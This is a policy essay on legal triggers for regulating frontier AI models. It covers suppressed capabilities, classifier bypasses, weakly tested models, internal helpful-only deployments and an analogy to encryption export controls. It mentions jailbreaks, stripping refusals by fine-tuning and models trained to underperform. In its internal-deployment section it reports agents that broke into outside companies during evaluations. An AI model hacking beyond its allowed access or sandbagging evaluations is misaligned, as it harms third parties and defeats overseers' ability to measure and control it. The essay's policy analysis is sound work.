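lowest possible score = tasks solved without a block

highest possible score = tasks solved without a block + tasks blocked

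If the classifiers flag every task, as on ProgramBench, the underlying model's score could be anywhere from 0 to 100, so the test gives no information about it. When a safeguard is hidden, testers can't calculate the range of possible scores, because nobody outside the company knows how many answers the safeguard affected. Evaluators should therefore publish the number of blocked tasks beside every score, and a law that relies on outside benchmarks should require this.

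Published scores also change when the filter changes. After Fable 5 returned in July, Mercor's *Fable 5 is back. Here's what changed* reported that it scored 54.8 percent on a software engineering test, roughly 10 points less than in June. Opus 4.8 scored 45.3 percent, so Fable 5 had lost about half its lead. Mercor attributes the drop mainly to the new classifier, which sent more harmless coding requests to Opus 4.8. A legal threshold of 60 percent on this test would have covered Fable 5 in June but not in July, although stolen weights would have been just as useful to a thief in either month.

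Only Anthropic, or someone it gave a version without safeguards, could close this gap. To its credit, the company published results for Mythos 5 with safeguards off in the same document as Fable 5's results. Readers could see that the hacking ability was present but blocked, at least on the tests that Anthropic chose.

### What set off the directive

Nothing in the public record suggests that the weights changed between June 9 and June 12. Anthropic had published the model's hacking scores at launch, and it says the US government helped test the safeguards in the weeks before. The evidence about how easily someone could get past those safeguards did change. The directive is therefore best understood as a response to a drop in the effort needed to elicit the capabilities, though this is an inference, because the letter contained no explanation.

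A newly discovered bypass has one clear advantage as a legal trigger over a compute count or an unguarded test score, because it reflects what attackers can actually do. Its weakness in June was that no published rule specified how severe a bypass had to be to justify a suspension, even though Anthropic had predicted that people would find narrow jailbreaks. Anthropic's warning that the whole industry would come to a halt is persuasive if any narrow bypass is enough. It is much less persuasive if officials feared that this particular bypass would grow into a broader one, and they have not said which was the case.

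Export controls were also a poor fit because they restrict access by nationality, which Anthropic could not check, so an order aimed at foreigners cut off Americans too. A rule written for suppressed abilities could have required something narrower, such as sending more coding requests to Opus 4.8 until the new classifier was ready. Anthropic later did much the same thing voluntarily.

One case is not enough to judge whether the suspension made anyone safer. Anthropic said on June 12 that nobody had shown it a jailbreak with a harmful result, but if the suspension prevented an attack, there would be no record of it. The case was also easy in some respects, because Anthropic acknowledged the suppressed ability and had measured it. A regulator would have had much less evidence if a company had trained the model to underperform or had tested it badly. The government could restore the earlier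 situation with a letter only because the weights had never left Anthropic's control. If Anthropic had published them, the bypass would hardly have mattered, because anyone could have run the model without its classifiers from the first day.

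## Arguments over where the legal trigger should sit

The Commerce Department acted against Fable 5 only after researchers had found a way past its safeguards. Some proposals would have imposed legal duties on Anthropic long before that, and others would have imposed none. The proposals differ on which fact should trigger a duty: what the weights contain, what a realistic attacker could elicit, how much the model adds to other available tools, how the product behaves, or how large the company is. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes a useful threshold as a compromise between what deserves scrutiny and what regulators can measure, and the proposals strike that compromise in different ways.

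### What the weights contain

No law uses this trigger in pure form. The nearest examples are the March 2024 version of SB 1047 and the company frameworks that rate a model before considering its safeguards. The case for it is that safeguards can fail within days, as one of Fable 5's did, and that classifiers offer no protection once someone has stolen or published the weights. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) cites a RAND report which found that companies may need government help to stop well-resourced states from stealing weights. If so, regulators should plan for a hostile government running a dangerous model without its safeguards.

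Nobody can read capabilities directly from a model's weights, so regulators would depend heavily on the developer's own tests. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Carnegie Endowment, 2025) that a law covering only developers whose models have dangerous properties would give developers a reason not to investigate or disclose those properties. That would be especially harmful because the public gets much of its information about the risks from the same companies.

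The objection is a convincing reason not to use latent capability to decide which companies a law covers. It is a weaker reason not to use latent capability to decide what those companies must do, because the law can require them to test for it first. Ball and Ramakrishnan themselves accept that it might be reasonable to regulate a developer whose system clearly exhibits highly dangerous capabilities, though they advise caution.

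Developers could also complain that the trigger doesn't account for their safeguards, since a company that spends $10 million a year on classifiers crosses the threshold at the same point as one that spends nothing. A regulator can still give credit for safeguards at the release stage, as the company frameworks do. The trigger does account for data filtering, because filtering changes what the weights contain.

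### What a realistic actor could elicit

The EU's Code of Practice and the Frontier Model Forum both call for testers to match the abilities of people who might misuse a model. This standard reflects how misuse happens, since knowledge that nobody can extract doesn't help a weapon maker.

However, someone has to choose which actor a threshold assumes. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) finds that industry thresholds often fail to specify whether a novice or an expert is using the model, so companies may test without properly considering experts. This choice can determine whether a model crosses the threshold. In the invented chemistry example, the refusing model would stay below a threshold of 50 correct answers if the assumed attacker could use only published jailbreaks, but not if the attacker could fine-tune it.

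A regulator could name the types of actors who might try to recover a suppressed capability and require a capability score for each. One might be an amateur using published jailbreaks on a hosted model, and another might be a small expert team with $100,000 to spend on an open model. Such figures would need regular revision, so an agency could set them more easily than a legislature.

During the 2024 debate over SB 1047, one critic compared holding developers responsible for later fine-tuning to banning blank books because a buyer could write weapon instructions in one. The comparison fits a model that would need as much training as a new one, but not a model that stops refusing after 300 examples, because its developer has already done most of the training.

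### Marginal uplift

A third group would regulate a model according to how much it adds to what people can already do. NTIA took this approach in the *Recommendations* of its 2024 report on open-weight models. The agency found too little evidence of marginal risk either to justify restricting open weights at that time or to rule out restrictions later. It wanted the government to consider intervening if marginal risks came to substantially outweigh marginal benefits.

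One argument is that restricting a model achieves little if attackers can easily use another one, yet still burdens honest users. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) accordingly bases its requirements on how an open model compares with the best closed ones. A model that exceeds them would get the most intensive testing before release, an outside audit and continuous monitoring. A model level with them would go through standardized tests, and one well below them would face much lighter measures.

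At least one developer's framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), sets a stricter condition, reserving the highest risk level for a model that would "uniquely enable" a threat scenario. Read literally, this would exempt two companies whose models could each help someone make the same pathogen, because neither model is unique. SB 1047 avoided this problem by comparing a model with a world in which no covered models were available.

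The main objection, which Wallace and colleagues raised about open models, is that total risk can keep rising while each release adds only a little. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) calls this a "boiling frog" effect. Suppose novices without AI complete 10 percent of a harmless imitation of a weapons task, and a rule restricts any model that raises this share by more than 10 percentage points over the best existing tool. Five successive releases then raise it to 18, 26, 34, 42 and 50 percent. The rule restricts none of them because each adds only 8 points, even though novices now complete five times as much of the task as they did without AI.

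A fixed baseline of 10 percent would catch the second release. But it would also catch a later model that scored 26 when an equally good one was already on thousands of private computers, and restricting it would protect almost nobody. A fixed baseline is therefore better for deciding how urgently the public needs other defenses than for deciding whether to block a particular release.

NTIA uses the term "policymaking runway" for the period between a leading closed model gaining an ability and open models matching it. Restrictions on open models work best during that period, because an ability may be impossible to remove once it appears in published weights. If a regulator waits for an open release before measuring uplift, the period will already be over. The AI Security Institute estimated that it lasted only a few months for hacking in 2026.

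### Deployed behavior and actual use

Some critics of model regulation want the law to focus on real-world risk. Newsom's 2024 veto message, quoted in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025), contrasted a compute threshold with one that would "evaluate the system's actual risks regardless of these factors." This does not commit him to a trigger based on behavior, since a system's actual risks can include theft of its weights. The developer with the "uniquely enable" standard more explicitly wants to avoid "over-ascribing risk based on the presence of a particular capability alone."

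A trigger based on deployed behavior rewards safeguards that work, and a regulator can check the product with an ordinary account. But it also rewards cosmetic suppression, since a company can pass by training a model to refuse a list of obvious questions. If the regulator responds by using better jailbreaks, the test starts to measure what people can elicit from the model.

Use-based regulation imposes duties that depend on what a customer does with AI. Advocates say it leaves developers free to experiment. Ball and Ramakrishnan object that some dangers, such as a tendency to deceive, form during training, and that users can rarely detect or fix them. They also think use-based rules can be more burdensome than they look. They cite HB 1709, a Texas bill under consideration until March 2025, which would have required impact assessments for AI systems that affect decisions about jobs, loans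 and other services. They argue that an employer might have needed an assessment just to advertise a job on social media, because the platform's algorithm decides who sees the ad.

Rules triggered by how a model is used are reasonable for a bank that automates loan decisions, but they offer little protection against a bioweapon, because the first harmful use may be the attack itself.

### Regulating the company

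Ball and Ramakrishnan would base the law's coverage on the developer's size. Their sample statute covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced, general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. Suppressing a model's capability or testing for it carelessly would therefore not change whether a developer is covered.

Supporters of placing the trigger at the company rather than the model compare AI companies to banks. What a drugmaker does after a drug ships does not usually make the drug more dangerous, but a failure in a bank's procedures can quickly make a safe product risky. Fable 5 fits the comparison with banks, because the danger from the same weights depended on how well Anthropic's classifiers were working at the time.

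Model thresholds have also missed important systems. OpenAI's o1-mini, released in 2024, beat many leading models at programming but almost certainly used too little training compute for SB 1047 to cover it. Ball also wrote in an earlier paper, *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), that models may soon keep learning after release, which would make a single "model" harder to define. Under a company-based law, a developer could instead regularly report any major new capability it had discovered in systems it was training, storing or deploying, along with the tests it had used.

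The approach also covers dangers that arise from interactions between models. Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine a company with a powerful autonomous model that lacks secret data on biological threats and a weaker model that has it. Either might be tolerable alone, but the weaker model could supply the data to the powerful one. A law that assessed each model separately could miss this danger.

Companies might try to evade the threshold by splitting their spending among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already have ways to treat related firms as one, and that such attempts would be obvious with only five to ten American developers at the frontier. They admit that they have no very good answer to dangerous models from smaller developers. Someone who downloads a model and strips out its refusals for $1,000 would spend far less than the threshold.

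The proposal determines who must report capabilities and protect weights, but a statute would still have to specify whether a capability hidden by refusals counts.

### What a developer gains by testing weakly

Any trigger that depends on the developer's own test results gives the developer a reason to test badly. Suppose, as an illustration, that crossing a threshold would cost a company $20 million in security and delays. Thorough testing costs $2 million and has a 60 percent chance of revealing the dangerous ability, while trying a few prompts on the public version costs $100,000 and has a 10 percent chance. The company's expected total cost is then $14 million with thorough testing and $2.1 million with a few prompts.

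expected cost of thorough testing = 2 + 0.6 × 20 = $14 million

expected cost of weak testing = 0.1 + 0.1 × 20 = $2.1 million

Weak testing saves the company $11.9 million on average, but it adds a 50 percent chance that the company will miss an ability it would otherwise have found. If the regulator discovers a quarter of those misses, the chance of getting caught is 12.5 percent. Thorough testing is then cheaper only if getting caught costs the company more than $95 million ($11.9 million ÷ 0.125). If the regulator discovers every miss, that threshold falls to about $24 million. Giving outside testers access to the unguarded model can therefore deter weak testing as much as a much larger fine would.

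A trigger based on marginal uplift also gives companies an incentive to release second. A company whose model is slightly weaker than a rival's can wait for the rival to publish, then argue that its own release adds nothing. Regulators could reduce this incentive by excluding very recent models from the baseline.

### The same weights inside the company

A rule about the public product may miss the copy that the developer's staff use. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer from the evaluation group Apollo Research, explains that internal systems can differ in their safeguards, who has access to them and what the company uses them for, such as automating AI research. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, add that companies often use helpful-only models for internal research. Such systems may also be able to change code or start training runs, which a public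 chatbot cannot do.

At a briefing in September 2026, Alan Chan, a researcher at the think tank GovAI, told reporters that "internal safeguards have not been deployed" in models inside the labs. *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026) reports that Chan called running models with cyber safeguards off a possible factor in recent incidents, though he did not name any incident. OpenAI and Anthropic, the two leading companies, have acknowledged specific cases. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, and Anthropic's Claude models hacked three companies while running without the monitoring and classifiers used in the public versions.

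Those incidents happened in evaluations, which complicates the case for testing without safeguards. A helpful-only model gives the best measure of capability, but it is also the version regulators would least want connected to the internet. A law that requires such tests should also require the developer to contain the model during them. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) suggests that governments consider requiring isolated environments, such as networks with no outside connection, for certain evaluations and uses of systems that automate AI research.

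They also find that current reporting laws either cover internal AI research inadequately or do not specify what to measure. Their possible remedies include independent evaluation before a company starts using a model internally, and auditors who work inside the company. OpenAI's chief scientist and a co-founder of Anthropic are co-authors, so some people inside AI companies share outside critics' concern about this gap.

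California and New York require large developers to assess the catastrophic risks from internal use of their models and send regulators confidential summaries every quarter. Developers must also review their assessments before using a model "extensively" inside the company, but Kwon and Casper point out that neither law defines the word. In Europe, a company must submit its detailed report on a model's capabilities when it places the model on the market, so regulators may receive only a general description of safety procedures for a model kept internal. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) also finds no standard procedure for public reporting on internal models.

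Employees using an unguarded model can elicit its abilities with almost no effort, so triggers based on weights and on elicitation give nearly the same result. A trigger based on public behavior gives no useful result. One based on marginal uplift also fits badly, because part of the danger is that the model will act on its own, and having other tools available does not reduce that danger. A company-based trigger covers internal use automatically, but regulators would still need to know the model's tendencies and permissions to judge the risk.

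### A precedent from encryption

Export law has faced a similar problem with products that contain encryption but ship with it switched off. A manufacturer might sell a network device whose encryption works only after the customer enters a license key. The American controls follow a list from the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of governments that coordinate their export rules. BIS's *Cryptographic Activation*, guidance from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, explains when dormant encryption counts. Other conditions also apply, but these are the main cases, with the closest AI equivalents:

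| State of the encryption | Does this control apply? | Closest AI equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can use it | No | A model that never learned the subject |
| Off, and only a secure mechanism can activate it | No | A hosted model with strong safeguards, which the developer lifts only for vetted customers |
| Off, but the activation mechanism is not secure | Yes | A model with weak safeguards |
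| Already activated, or usable without activation | Yes | A helpful-only model |

The exemption for dormant encryption is well established. BIS explains that it stood in a separate note until officials moved it into the main text after the 2016 changes to the Wassenaar list, without altering its scope. The Hong Kong Trade and Industry Department's control list, amended in 2025, also exempts inactive functions only if users must activate them securely. These rules show that a legislature can treat a dormant ability as absent if it is securely locked, which is close to a trigger based on what a realistic actor could elicit.

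But the comparison fails in several ways. An encryption key is part of a mechanism that the manufacturer builds and ties to one product or customer, whereas outsiders usually discover jailbreaks, and anyone who learns one can use it. The manufacturer also knows what encryption it installed, while an AI developer cannot list every ability its model has. There is still no accepted standard for when a classifier is "secure", as Anthropic's dispute with the government showed.

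Publication creates the biggest difference between regulating encryption and regulating AI. BIS guidance places certain publicly available encryption outside the export regulations. If AI law copied that exemption, a developer could escape control by publishing a model's weights, which is when its safeguards become easiest to remove. Export duties also arise only when someone exports or transfers an item, so they would not require a company to test a model or supervise its internal use.

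### Three models that behave alike

Three hypothetical models illustrate how the triggers differ. One company, which spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research, built all three with the same size and training compute. They behave the same in ordinary use, and none gives the public useful help with dangerous biology. The filtered model never learned the subject. The unlearned model did, but its developer then suppressed the knowledge with a method that a little retraining can reverse. The guarded model still has all its biology knowledge and was not trained to refuse, but classifiers block dangerous requests.

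The table shows which models each trigger would cover. The column for stolen weights shows what the developer should prepare for, since a thief will not obey the law.

| Trigger | Closed weights | Stolen weights | Open weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the weights contain | Unlearned and guarded | Unlearned and guarded | Unlearned and guarded |
| What a realistic actor could elicit | Guarded, if users can get past the classifiers | Unlearned and guarded | Unlearned and guarded |
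| Marginal uplift | Guarded, if a bypass gives more help than other tools | Unlearned and guarded, unless the thief has an equally good model | Unlearned and guarded, unless an equally good open model exists |
| Deployed behavior | None | None | Guarded, because users can run it without the classifiers |
| Company size | All three | All three | All three, but not copies that small developers modify |

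The unlearned model is the easiest to misjudge, because telling it apart from the filtered model may require a retraining test. A law based on deployed behavior would let the company publish both models.

The guarded model might be the safest of the three to offer as a hosted product, if its classifiers are excellent and the developer can repair them. It becomes the most dangerous once the developer publishes it for anyone to download, because users do not even have to retrain it to recover the suppressed capability.

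The filtered model does best in every row except the last, but an attacker could still supply the missing information in the prompt. Testers should therefore give the model realistic documents and tools before its developer claims credit for filtering.

### Separate triggers for separate duties

Using one trigger for every duty produces bad results when a model has dangerous biology knowledge that classifiers keep from customers. If the law bases both release and security duties on what customers can elicit, a model with good classifiers passes, and the company may legally keep the weights on a poorly protected server, where a thief could get all of that knowledge. If the law bases both on what the weights contain, the company must protect them properly but can never offer the model to the public, however good the classifiers are.

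Security duties should therefore depend on what a capable thief could elicit after removing every safeguard that can be removed. The unlearned and guarded models would need strong protection. The filtered model's biology risk would call for less protection, but its hacking ability might still justify the same security.

For release decisions, the relevant measure is what people could elicit with the access they will have. Working classifiers can therefore count in favor of a hosted model but not a downloadable one. Measuring uplift can then help a regulator judge whether blocking the release would achieve anything. A later order to suspend a product could depend on evidence that a safeguard had failed, and an agreed severity scale for jailbreaks would help regulators assess that evidence.

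Reporting and testing duties have to begin before anyone knows what a model can do, so no capability trigger suits them well. A trigger based on company spending or training compute suits them better, because a developer cannot lower either one by running weak tests. All three models would then go through the same initial tests.

Several triggers would make a law longer and give companies more definitions to dispute. The burden would still be manageable if the spending threshold came first, because only a few firms would face the other triggers. Smaller developers that publish weights would need a separate rule. It could require testing before any open release that approaches the capability level at which a closed model needed special protection. Regulators would already know which abilities are dangerous from the larger companies' reports, often several months before an open model caught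 up.
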